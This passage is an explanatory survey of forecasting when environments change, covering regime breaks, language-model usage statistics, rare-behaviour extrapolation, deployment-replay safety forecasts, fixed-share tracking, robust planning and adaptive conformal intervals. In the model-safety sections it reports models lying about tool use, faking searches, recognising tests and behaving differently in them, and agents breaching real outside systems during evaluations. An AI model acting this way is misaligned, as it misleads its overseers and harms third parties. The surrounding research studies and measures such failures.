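If the town replaces its paving with a material that drains better, the same drop in temperature will produce less ice, and the robot's coefficients will be wrong. The interest-rate model would fail similarly if a new kind of monetary policy produced a regime unlike any of the seven before it.

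Moving the assumption up a level helps when the new constant is more stable than the old one. Water freezes at about the same temperature every winter, so a relation between temperature and ice should hold for longer than a fixed 5% chance of freezing. The argument is weaker for interest rates, because no comparable law makes the next regime resemble earlier ones. Two of the six breaks, in October 1979 and October 1982, coincide with the start and end of a deliberate change in how the US Federal Reserve conducted monetary policy.

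There must also be enough past changes to estimate the new constant. The robot's four battery levels have an average of 6% and a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If new levels follow a bell curve, a 95% range for the next one is 6 ± 7.7, which runs from below zero to almost 14%. With seven past levels and the same average and standard deviation, the range would be 6 ± 5.7. With only two, it would be 6 ± 34, which is almost useless for predicting the next level.

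Pesaran and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that the chance of a break depends on measured variables such as the likelihood of an oil-price shock. That could help predict when breaks occur, which their model treats as random. But estimating each additional relation requires data from past breaks, and their record has only six. A forecaster could also let the common distribution change over time, but would have no observed change in it to learn from.

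A simpler method can be better when a break is unlikely before the forecast ends. Pesaran and colleagues expect a forecast based only on the last regime to do well if that regime has lasted long enough to give precise estimates. For the robot's battery, the possibility of a break changes next week's forecast by only 0.1 points. It matters much more for the forecast 50 weeks ahead, but mistakes about past breaks also harm that forecast the most.

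### What theory can guarantee

Theorists have asked how little has to stay constant for past data to support any guarantee about the future. In *Forecasting Non-Stationary Processes, and Estimating Their Parameters*, an entry in his online notebook, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2011) suggests that a forecaster needs only conditional stationarity. A process is conditionally stationary if the same recent history gives the same probabilities for what comes next, whatever the date. A Markov chain with a constant transition rule has this property even if it starts far from its long-run distribution. A regular cycle also has it if the recent history shows what point the cycle has reached.

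Conditional stationarity makes past cases relevant, but an operator still needs enough of them. If tomorrow's weather depends on the last ten days and each day is clear or bad, there are 1,024 possible histories, and ten years of daily records contain fewer than four cases of each on average.

Without some restriction of this kind, no method can work. Shalizi imagines an adversary who waits until the forecaster has established a trend and then reverses it. The reversal never contradicts the earlier data. In his view, a forecaster can either limit the kinds of process considered possible or settle for low regret, which means doing nearly as well as the best of a given set of forecasters in hindsight. Low regret does not require accurate forecasts, since all the forecasters in the set may be bad.

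Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, measure how much the future may differ from the past instead of assuming that it doesn't. The forecaster gives each past observation t a weight qₜ, with the weights adding up to 1. *Time Series Prediction* (2017) writes out a version of their measure, the discrepancy, for a predictor that may change at each step:

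disc(q) = sup | Σₜ qₜ (L_T₊₁(hₜ) − Lₜ(hₜ)) |

Here Lₜ(hₜ) is the expected loss of predictor hₜ at time t, given everything before it, and T + 1 is the time of the forecast. The term "sup" means that the formula takes the largest value over all the sequences of predictors under consideration. The discrepancy is therefore the most by which a weighted average of past losses could misstate the loss to come. The guarantee has the form

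future loss ≤ weighted past loss + discrepancy + estimation error

Weights that favour recent data often reduce the discrepancy, but they increase the estimation error because they effectively use fewer observations. Suppose one fixed rule for the robot has error rates of 10%, 12%, 14% and 16% in four successive years. Weighting the first three years equally gives an average of 12%, which is four points below the fourth year's rate. Putting all the weight on the third year reduces the gap to two points but uses only a third of the data.

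The discrepancy depends on the next loss, which nobody has observed. The operator can measure the two-point gap between the third year and the three-year average, but not the further gap between the third year and the fourth. The measured gap would be the same even if the error rate jumped to 30% in the fourth year. Kuznetsov and Mohri derive bounds from an empirical discrepancy, which they calculate from past data, and use it to build forecasting algorithms whose best solution a computer can find efficiently. Such an estimate can support a guarantee about the next step only if that step is close to the recent past, so it allows for gradual drift but not for a sudden break at the next step.

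Prospective learning allows for larger changes if they follow a pattern the learner can discover. De Silva and colleagues argue that machine learning usually assumes the future distribution will either match the past, which is often too optimistic, or change in the most harmful way, which is often too pessimistic. They treat the data as one random process and look for a sequence of predictors, one for each future time, instead of a single predictor.

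They define two standards of success. A process is strongly learnable if some learner can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk, and weakly learnable if some learner can do better than chance. Ordinary training, which ignores time and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on past data, can fail to meet even the weaker standard, as in their example with odd and even times.

De Silva and colleagues prove that a version of training that takes time into account can succeed under certain conditions on the process and the loss. Roughly, the sequences of predictors the learner considers must include some that come close to the best possible, and each sequence's average past loss must become a reliable guide to its future loss. Besides being given the date, the learner must consider predictors that treat different dates alike, such as all odd days or all Januaries, because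 no date ever repeats.

Their learners succeeded on synthetic problems and on image sequences with changing tasks, where ordinary training and several continual-learning methods failed. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) adds a version based on decision trees and extends the approach to foraging, where it reports preliminary results competitive with reinforcement learning.

The theorem describes what happens as the record grows without limit, so it does not guarantee that the record at hand is long enough. A prospective learner could discover a yearly weather cycle, but not from the September footage that the robot's makers began with.

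## Does past use of a language model predict its future use?

A language model's environment consists mostly of the requests people make and the tools it can use, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A model that explains algebra well may still make mistakes when editing a company's files, so its overall failure rate depends on the mix of requests. Developers usually forecast that mix from recent use, and the companies that run large language models have only a few years of usage records.

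### How the mix has moved

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted consumer conversations with OpenAI's chatbot by topic in *How People Use ChatGPT*, covering the period from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the number of conversations at 1.5 million. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of them, and computer programming for a small share. The purposes people used it for changed over time. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, the share of use unrelated to work rises from 53% in 2024 to 73% in 2025.

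Anthropic publishes a similar record, the Economic Index, for its model Claude. Until March 2026, each edition relied on a sample from about one week. Recent samples contain a million consumer conversations and a million transcripts from the API, the interface other companies use to build Claude into their software. Claude itself matches each transcript to a task in O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves, and classifies how much the user delegated. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.

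| Share of consumer conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27% | 39% | 32% | – |
| Ten most common tasks | 21% | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| Coursework | – | – | 19% | 12% |
| Personal use | – | – | 35% | 42% |

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic Economic Index report*, interpreted the rise in directive use from 27% to 39% as growing willingness to give Claude autonomy. If the share had kept rising at the same pace, it would have reached about 44% by November. The January edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), reported 32%. A forecast of no change from 39% would have missed by 7 points, and the extrapolation by 12. Anthropic still sees an underlying trend towards automation, because the November share was higher than the initial 27%. But the three measurements fit random movement around a stable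 level about as well as they fit a slow trend with one unusual month.

Coding made up about a third of consumer conversations with Claude, so one developer's usage data can be a poor guide to how people use another developer's model.

### Users, products and classifiers

Sampling error explains little of these movements, because a share of 32% in a random sample of a million conversations has a standard error of only about 0.05 percentage points. The causes must lie in who uses the model, when they use it, what the product lets them do, or how the classifier labels the conversations. A forecaster needs to separate these causes because a school holiday affects use only until a known date, while a new product may change it permanently.

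Coursework's share fell partly because of when the sample was taken. *Learning curves*, the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), notes that students in some countries were on holiday during the February sample. A fall in one share also raises the others. If the ratio of work to personal use had stayed the same, the drop in coursework alone would have raised personal use from 35% to 38%.

New users probably explain part of the remaining four points. Anthropic reports that more people began signing up around February and that many of them were casual users. The newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. The sample leaves out everyone who signed up a year ago and has since stopped using Claude, so this difference doesn't show that people use Claude less for personal matters as they gain experience.

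The mix of people using ChatGPT also changed. Chatterji and colleagues found that early users were disproportionately male, that the gender gap later narrowed dramatically, and that use grew faster in lower-income countries. A forecast of overall use can therefore be wrong even if each group keeps its habits, because the mix of groups can change.

Product changes are harder to predict from old conversations. Anthropic suggests that file creation, memory between conversations, and reusable instructions called Skills may have encouraged people to collaborate with Claude in November instead of delegating. Coding was also moving from chat to Claude Code, which works on software through the API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in consumer conversations and rose by 14% in the API. Someone who saw only the chats might have concluded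 that people were losing interest in coding.

The same request can also become a different kind of task in a new product. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition, compared conversations that produced blog posts or articles. The median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat products (including Cowork, a newer product for longer tasks) but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Across all kinds of output, Claude Code users gave the model 0.37 points more autonomy on a five-point scale. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks. The gap was still 0.26 points when both groups used the same class of model, so model choice can't account for all of it.

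Anthropic also changed the classifier, using Claude Sonnet 4 to label the August conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label those from November. It says such changes usually have modest effects, but this one coincided with the seven-point fall in directive use. Running both classifiers on the same conversations would show how much of the fall came from the change in classifier. Claude Code also splits one coding job into many small API calls, and the classifier labels each call as a separate task, which makes the work look more varied than it is.

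The June edition replaced the weekly samples with continuous ones, which reveal regular cycles. Personal use rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Developers can predict these swings from the calendar. But Anthropic warns that chat transcripts, which form the longest series in the record, no longer fully capture how people use AI, because sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that the model carries out by itself.

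### A forecast from three months of use

Anthropic also tried to forecast where use would grow. It divided each US state's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so that a state with average use per person scores 1. It then assumed that the logarithm of each score shrinks by the same factor β every three months:

ln(score now) = β × ln(score three months ago)

The simplest estimate, from August and November 2025, was β = 0.77, meaning that 77% of a state's distance from the average remains after each quarter. That distance would fall by 90% in ln(0.1) / ln(0.77) = 8.8 quarters, or just over two years. But sampling error makes this estimate too low, because a state that scored too high by chance in August will probably score lower in November even if its use hasn't changed. One correction for this raised β to 0.89, which lengthens the time to about five years. Anthropic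 therefore forecast roughly equal use across states in two to five years, but warned that the estimate relied on only three months of change.

Anthropic repeated the calculation with the February data and got five to nine years, which barely overlaps the earlier range. The model assumes a constant rule for how use spreads, but one more quarter of data substantially changed the estimate of that rule.

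### When a small share of use causes most failures

Suppose a model fails in 1 of 100,000 chats and 1 of 1,000 agent tasks, in which it carries out many steps with tools by itself. If agent tasks make up 1% of use, the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000199

or about 20 failures per million uses. If agent tasks grow to 10% of use, it becomes

0.90 × 0.00001 + 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.000109

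or 109 per million, about 5.5 times as many. The model is no worse at either kind of task, so the whole increase comes from the mix, as in Poudel's identity. If total use also doubles, the number of failures rises elevenfold.

Past use gives little warning that agent tasks are a hundred times as risky as chats. A random sample of 100,000 old requests would include 1,000 agent tasks, and there is a 37% chance that none of them would fail, which would leave the developer with no sign of the higher risk.

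### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

Even if the mix of queries stays the same, a deployed model will receive far more queries than anyone can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this by estimating each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response will show a given behaviour. This probability can be far too small for the behaviour to appear during testing. The paper then extrapolates from the extreme quantiles, the few test queries with the highest probabilities.

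The method relies on a regularity in the highest elicitation probability, p_max. As the number of queries n grows, −log(p_max) tends to fall along a straight line if one plots both quantities on logarithmic scales. In an invented example, it halves with every tenfold increase in n:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
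| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A test that ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly miss the behaviour. After 100,000 queries, at least one user would probably have sent a query with a one in ten chance of producing it.

Jones and colleagues report that they can forecast the emergence of undesirable behaviours, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis, as the number of queries grows by up to three orders of magnitude. Wu and Hilton had earlier studied a narrower case, the chance that a model produces one specific token (a word or part of a word) in response to synthetic prompts.

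The extrapolation from few queries to many assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it doesn't allow for a change in the mix. If agent tasks make up 1% of the 1,000 test queries, only ten of them provide evidence of how agent tasks behave at the extreme, and the line may fit only the chats. People who want the behaviour also try variations and share the ones that work, so queries with high elicitation probabilities may become common sooner than the line suggests.

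### Replaying past conversations

A developer can also test a new model on conversations that people had with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they do this at OpenAI:

1. They pick a random user message from recent ChatGPT conversations and keep everything before it.
2. They delete everything after it and have the new model write the next response.
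3. Another model checks the response for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about using a tool.
4. The share of responses with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.

Once the new model is in use, they run the same checks on real conversations and compare the rates.

Replayed conversations have an advantage over tests written by researchers, because models often recognise the latter and may behave differently in them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

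The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four successive models between August 2025 and March 2026. For the GPT-5.4 forecasts, the researchers replayed conversations with GPT-5.2. They revised the method after GPT-5.4's release, but fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The table shows the rates per 100,000 responses for four of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
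|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first column is also a persistence forecast. The replay was more accurate than that forecast for the first two rows and less accurate for the others. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The true rate was 21 times the replay's forecast.

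The replay scored better than persistence on 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to how little many rates changed between the two models. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay had the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases. Where it changed by less, the replay did so in only 3 of 9. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't pick the better method for each one. Unlike persistence, the replay also predicts whether a rate will go up or down. Over three releases, it got the direction right for 84% of the larger changes.

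Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs from the three releases. That figure is weak evidence of the replay's value, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for persistence.

To isolate the effect of using older requests, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations and compared the results with those from GPT-5.2's conversations. If the older requests had been the only source of error, the largest miss would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real product, such as tools that worked differently. What people asked in ChatGPT changed too little over the few months between these models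 to ruin most forecasts.

Older conversations were less useful, but still informative. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Age may not be the only reason for the larger error. OpenAI points out that AI use has changed considerably since then, but also that the people who shared their chats with WildChat may have avoided sensitive subjects.

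All these results concern chat. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, the API, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, so their main test doesn't cover the uses where agent tasks are most likely to grow. They caution that the test isn't evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do. A replay is also likely to miss very rare failures. If one conversation in 10 million leads to a catastrophe, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

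### Tasks that use tools

Replaying an agent task is harder, because the next step depends on what the tools return. If the new model opens a file that the old model didn't, the record won't include that file's contents. Letting the model act on live systems would solve this problem but could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a third model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The imitation can therefore look realistic for tasks people already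 give to agents, but this result doesn't show which new tasks or tools will come next.

In 2026, AI models reached real systems during some evaluations that their developers believed were isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported similar breaches during misconfigured evaluations. In both cases, the developers' list of environments did not include real outside systems, much as hospital records from before 2020 did not include COVID-19.

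## What can be done when the next environment is unpredictable?

An operator who can't predict the next environment can still limit the damage. They can run several predictors and shift weight to whichever is doing best, plan for the worst transition matrix they consider plausible, or widen the system's error margins after it makes mistakes. Each method has a guarantee that doesn't depend on a correct forecast, but these guarantees are narrower than they first appear.

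### Following the best predictor

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, studied a forecaster who has several predictors, each of which may be the best for a while. In every round, each predictor gives a probability to each possible observation, and the forecaster uses a weighted average. When the observation xₜ arrives, their fixed-share algorithm updates the weight vᵢ of each of the N predictors:

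1. Multiply each weight by pᵢ(xₜ), the probability that the predictor gave to the observation, and rescale: ṽᵢ = vᵢ pᵢ(xₜ) / Σⱼ vⱼ pⱼ(xₜ).
2. Take a share s of every weight and divide it equally among the other predictors: vᵢ = (1 − s)ṽᵢ + s(1 − ṽᵢ) / (N − 1).

Without the second step, this would be ordinary Bayesian averaging, which assumes that one predictor is best throughout. Suppose the delivery robot has a predictor for normal pavement that predicts slips in 20% of minutes, and one for ice that predicts them in 80%. After 100 minutes with 20 slips, ordinary averaging puts the odds against the ice predictor at 4⁶⁰ to 1. If the pavement then freezes, ordinary averaging takes about another 100 minutes to switch to the ice predictor. With the second step and s = 0.01, the ice predictor's weight can't fall below 1%, and four slips in a row raise it from there to 77%.

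These two steps are the same as those of the filter for hidden environments. The first is the filter's update, and the second is its prediction step for a Markov chain that keeps the present predictor with probability 1 − s and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Mourtada and Maillard (2017) prove a general version of this equivalence in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*. The forecasts are exactly those of Bayesian inference over every possible sequence of predictors, with a Markov chain as the prior. With six predictors and 1,000 rounds, there are 6¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, but the algorithm stores only six weights.

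### Why the prior can be false

The guarantee applies to log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Log loss is measured in nats, and a forecast that gave a probability of one half to what happened has a log loss of 0.69 nats.

Fixed share gives the whole record a probability that is a sum over all sequences of predictors. Each term is the prior probability of a sequence times the probability that this sequence gave to the record. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

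loss of fixed share ≤ loss of any chosen sequence − ln(prior probability of that sequence)

This argument holds however the environments follow one another, even if an adversary chooses the data. If the real switches are nothing like a Markov chain, the prior may give the best sequence a very low probability, and the bound is then looser but still true.

With 6 predictors, 1,000 rounds and 10 switches, the prior probability of a sequence is 1/6 × (s/5)¹⁰ × (1 − s)⁹⁸⁹. At s = 0.01, which matches the actual rate of switching, its negative logarithm is about 74 nats. The formula divides s by 5 because, as *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes, Herbster and Warmuth don't allow a switch from a predictor to itself. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) proves the bound for a version that allows such switches, which adds 1.8 nats.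 Over 1,000 rounds, 74 nats means that the combined forecast gives each actual observation about 7% less probability, on average, than the best sequence with 10 switches, chosen in hindsight.

The bound can also be used to estimate the value of forecasting. Of the 74 nats, 56 come from not knowing when the switches will happen, 16 from not knowing which predictor will be best next, and 2 from not knowing which to start with. A system like RePro forecasts only which environment comes next, so even a perfect version could remove only those 16 nats.

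The operator has to choose s in advance, but a poor choice is not disastrous. Setting it ten times too low raises the bound to 88 nats, and setting it ten times too high raises it to 145. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* shows how to tune s automatically. This adds as much to the bound as estimating the bias of a coin would, about 4 nats here, but the memory needed grows with the length of the record. Mourtada and Maillard instead set the rate to 1/t in round t. Their bound for the same example is at most 96 nats, and the operator doesn't need to know the number of switches or rounds.

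### What low regret leaves out

Low regret doesn't help if all six predictors are useless on ice. Mourtada and Maillard reduce this problem with an algorithm that allows new predictors to be added at any time, so an operator can train one on an unfamiliar environment and add it without restarting the algorithm.

The loss is also uneven. Each switch adds 6.2 nats to the bound, and most of this can fall in the first few rounds after the switch, when the old predictor still has nearly all the weight.

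When the predictors are themselves learning, Koolen and van Erven ask whether each should learn from the whole record or only from the stretches on which it is in use. In their artificial example, with 10 segments of 100 observations, predictors that learned from the wrong data predicted so badly that Koolen and van Erven had to plot the losses on a logarithmic scale. Starting a fresh copy of every predictor in each round would fix this, but the computing time would then grow with the square of the record's length. They avoid most of that extra computing time when the predictors are hidden Markov models.

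The guarantee is weaker for some other measures of error. According to *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026), the extra loss from m switches among K predictors over T rounds grows like m log(KT) for log loss and similar measures, but like √(Tm log(KT)) for losses that are only assumed to be bounded.

Other recent work also uses the comparison with switching sequences. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to control how the weight is shared. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) applies the comparison to choosing how much past data an investment method should use.

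### Planning for the worst transition matrix

Fixed share improves predictions, but an operator often has to choose an action whose results depend on what comes next. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that the best plan can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of these are often far from accurate. They and Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, replace the single estimated matrix with a set of possible ones and choose the plan that does best in the worst case:

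V(e) = max over actions a of [ min over p in P(e, a) of Σₑ′ p(e′) (r(a, e′) + λV(e′)) ]

V(e) is the value of being in environment e, P(e, a) is the set of plausible transition probabilities from e under action a, r is the reward, and λ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Ordinary planning uses the same equation with a single transition distribution instead of the minimum over P(e, a).

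Suppose the operator has to choose the robot's tyres each morning, before knowing the day's weather. With normal tyres, the robot earns £100 on a clear day and loses £20 on a bad one. With winter tyres, it earns £85 on a clear day and £65 on a bad one. The operator uses the usual estimates of a 10% chance of bad weather after a clear day and 70% after a bad day, but either could be wrong by up to ten percentage points. The robot earns less in bad weather with either kind of tyre, so the worst transition matrix has chances of 20% and 80%.

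Winter tyres are better after a bad day under every matrix in the set. After a clear day, they are better only if the chance of bad weather is above 15%. The table shows average daily earnings over a long period.

| Tyres after a clear day | If the estimates are right | With the worst matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | £83.75 | £72.50 |
| Winter | £80.00 | £75.00 |

The operator would choose normal tyres under ordinary planning and winter tyres under robust planning. Winter tyres earn £3.75 a day less than normal tyres if the estimates are right, and £2.50 a day more in the worst case. If the estimated and worst-case matrices were the only possibilities, winter tyres would earn more on average only if the worst case had a probability above 60%. So robust planning is a poor way to raise average earnings. It suits an operator who can't put a probability on the worst case, or who couldn't survive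 it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a link between this kind of caution and risk aversion. If the distance between matrices is measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, planning against an adversary is the same problem as planning with a strong dislike of bad outcomes. How much to sacrifice for caution is then partly a matter of preference.

### How far the worst case reaches

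*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the value computed this way is a lower bound on the true value if the true transition probabilities lie in the set. Because the equation takes a new minimum at every step, the bound holds even if those probabilities change from day to day, as long as they stay within the same set.

Someone still has to choose those limits. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* derives them from past observations, as a confidence region that contains the unknown probabilities with a chosen degree of certainty. This protects against having too little data, but not against a change in the rule. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clear days were followed by a bad one. A 95% confidence interval for the chance of bad weather after a clear day then runs from about 8% to 12%. Winter tyres only become worthwhile at 15%, so the robust plan would use normal tyres.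 As the operator collects more data under the old rule, the interval narrows and gives less protection if the rule changes. An operator who fears a change has to widen the limits by judgement.

Widening the set may still leave out a new environment. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) allows the transition probabilities in each row to move by a fixed total, as in the tyre example, but probabilities of zero stay at zero. A set built this way around hospital records from before 2020 would not have covered COVID-19, however wide it was. The paper's tests with a wrong model also used a set sized to contain the true model, and an operator can't size a set that way.

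To stay practical, the method also needs a rectangular set, in which each row of the matrix can take its worst values regardless of the others. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) shows that planning with rectangular sets can take practically no more computation than ordinary planning. For general sets the problem is NP-hard, according to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), so no fast method is likely to exist. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that step-by-step equations like the one above work only for rectangular sets or sets equivalent to them.

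This restriction can make a plan too cautious. In the tyre example, the worst matrix has bad weather on half of all days. The operator may be sure that no more than 35% of days are ever bad, but that limit depends on both rows together, so a rectangular set can't express it.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) measured the trade-offs of caution in simulation. It made plans with five levels of caution and ran them in an environment where one transition probability was varied from 0.2 to 0.8. The more cautious plans did better when this probability was 0.6 or lower, and could do worse when it was higher. In Frozen Lake, another test in which an agent crosses slippery ice, every robust version of the planner beat the ordinary one. The tests covered a wide range of wrong models, so they favour caution more than a setting where the estimates are usually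 close would.

### Adjusting the error margin

A system can also leave its predictions unchanged and report how far off they may be. Conformal prediction estimates this from past errors. Suppose the robot's software predicts that a delivery will take 20 minutes, and 90% of its earlier predictions were within 4 minutes of the truth. It then reports a range of 16 to 24 minutes. This range has about a 90% chance of containing the true time if past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, but a distribution shift breaks this condition.

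Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the margin as results come in. Let α be the target error rate, here 0.1. At step t, the system sets its margin so that a share αₜ of past errors would have exceeded it. It then checks whether the true value fell outside the range (errₜ = 1) or inside it (errₜ = 0), and updates:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

With a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next range. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, which narrows the next range, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

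The guarantee is that after T steps

| share of misses − α | ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

The proof needs no assumption about the data. If αₜ falls below 0, the range includes every possible value, so the next step can't be a miss and αₜ goes back up. If αₜ rises above 1, the range is empty, so the next step must be a miss and αₜ comes back down. αₜ therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since each hit or miss moves it by a known amount, the miss rate can't stay far above its target for long.

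| Steps | Bound on the deviation | Possible share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.81 | Anything |
| 1,000 | 0.181 | 0% to 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 8% to 12% |

The bound applies to an average over time, so it guarantees almost nothing about the steps just after a shift. Suppose a road closure adds more time to every delivery than any past error, and the system doesn't update its list of past errors. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, it would miss 23 deliveries in a row before αₜ fell below 0. A step size of 0.05 would reduce this to 3 and make the bound about ten times tighter, but the range would swing between too narrow and infinitely wide.

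A useless method could meet the same target by reporting an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time, which would make it wrong exactly 10% of the time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore calls the guarantee weaker than the ordinary one, which gives a probability for each new case. The margins are useful only if the underlying predictions are reasonable.

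Gibbs and Candès prove a stronger result for environments that follow a hidden Markov model. If the right setting of αₜ changes slowly, the chance of a miss stays close to its target at a typical step as well as on average. The best step size in their bound is proportional to the square root of the average change in that setting from one step to the next. To choose the step size well, an operator therefore needs a modest forecast of how fast the environment will change.

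### How the margins do in practice

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 shares. They present results for four, chosen because a fixed setting clearly failed on them. Its coverage drifted far from 90%, especially for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive setting's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as chance allows. The adaptive setting did well on all 12 shares. Gibbs and Candès also predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, in the order of the time zones. Coverage dropped at each change of time zone with a fixed setting but stayed near 90% with the adaptive one.

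These results give little information about the first days after a shift, because the reported coverage of the shares is an average over 500 trading days. A run of 23 misses would lower that average by only about four percentage points.

In later tests the method again restored coverage, but one test showed that it can make the range wider than necessary. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that adaptive conformal inference recovered its target coverage after an abrupt shift, while the standard method did not. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) simulated a location shift. The adaptive method kept 90% coverage by widening its range in both directions, to an average of 8.67 units. A forecaster who knew the size of the shift could have moved the centre of the range instead and needed a width of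 only 3.43. Estimating the shift from recent errors, much as economic forecasters do, reduced the width to 5.50.

Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, attribute slow recovery after a shift to systems setting their margins from the errors of older versions of the model, even after the model has improved. Their method recalculates all the recent errors with the present model whenever a new result arrives, and it made the ranges up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods. It only works with models for which this recalculation takes little computation, which rules out most large neural networks.

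### When to forecast and when to hedge

If following a forecast instead of the cautious option gains G when the forecast is right and loses L when it is wrong, following it does better on average when the chance that it is right exceeds L / (G + L). For the tyres, G is £3.75 and L is £2.50, so the estimates need to be right more than 40% of the time. If a mistake loses 20 times what a success gains, the forecast has to be right more than 95% of the time. By the rule of three, establishing that would take about 60 forecasts without an error.

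Fixed share and adaptive conformal inference depend on fast feedback, because they learn only from results. If ice lasts 20 minutes and the evidence for it takes 4 minutes to build up, the robot uses the wrong predictor for a fifth of that time. A bank may wait two years to find out whether a borrower defaults, so if the economy changes every year, fixed share would always favour a model suited to an earlier economy. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed results as an open problem. Robust planning, by contrast, needs no feedback once the set is chosen.

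A guarantee about the average over 1,000 rounds is also little use when harm is irreversible or the first mistake ends the trial. An operator can make up for a late delivery, but not for a robot that hits a pedestrian or an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems.

| | Results arrive quickly | Results arrive late or never |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistakes are cheap and reversible** | Fixed share, with any forecast as one of the predictors | The forecast if it has beaten the latest-model baseline in past tests, otherwise the latest model |
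| **Mistakes are severe or irreversible** | Robust planning, with less caution as evidence comes in | Robust planning, with a set that the operator widens by judgement |

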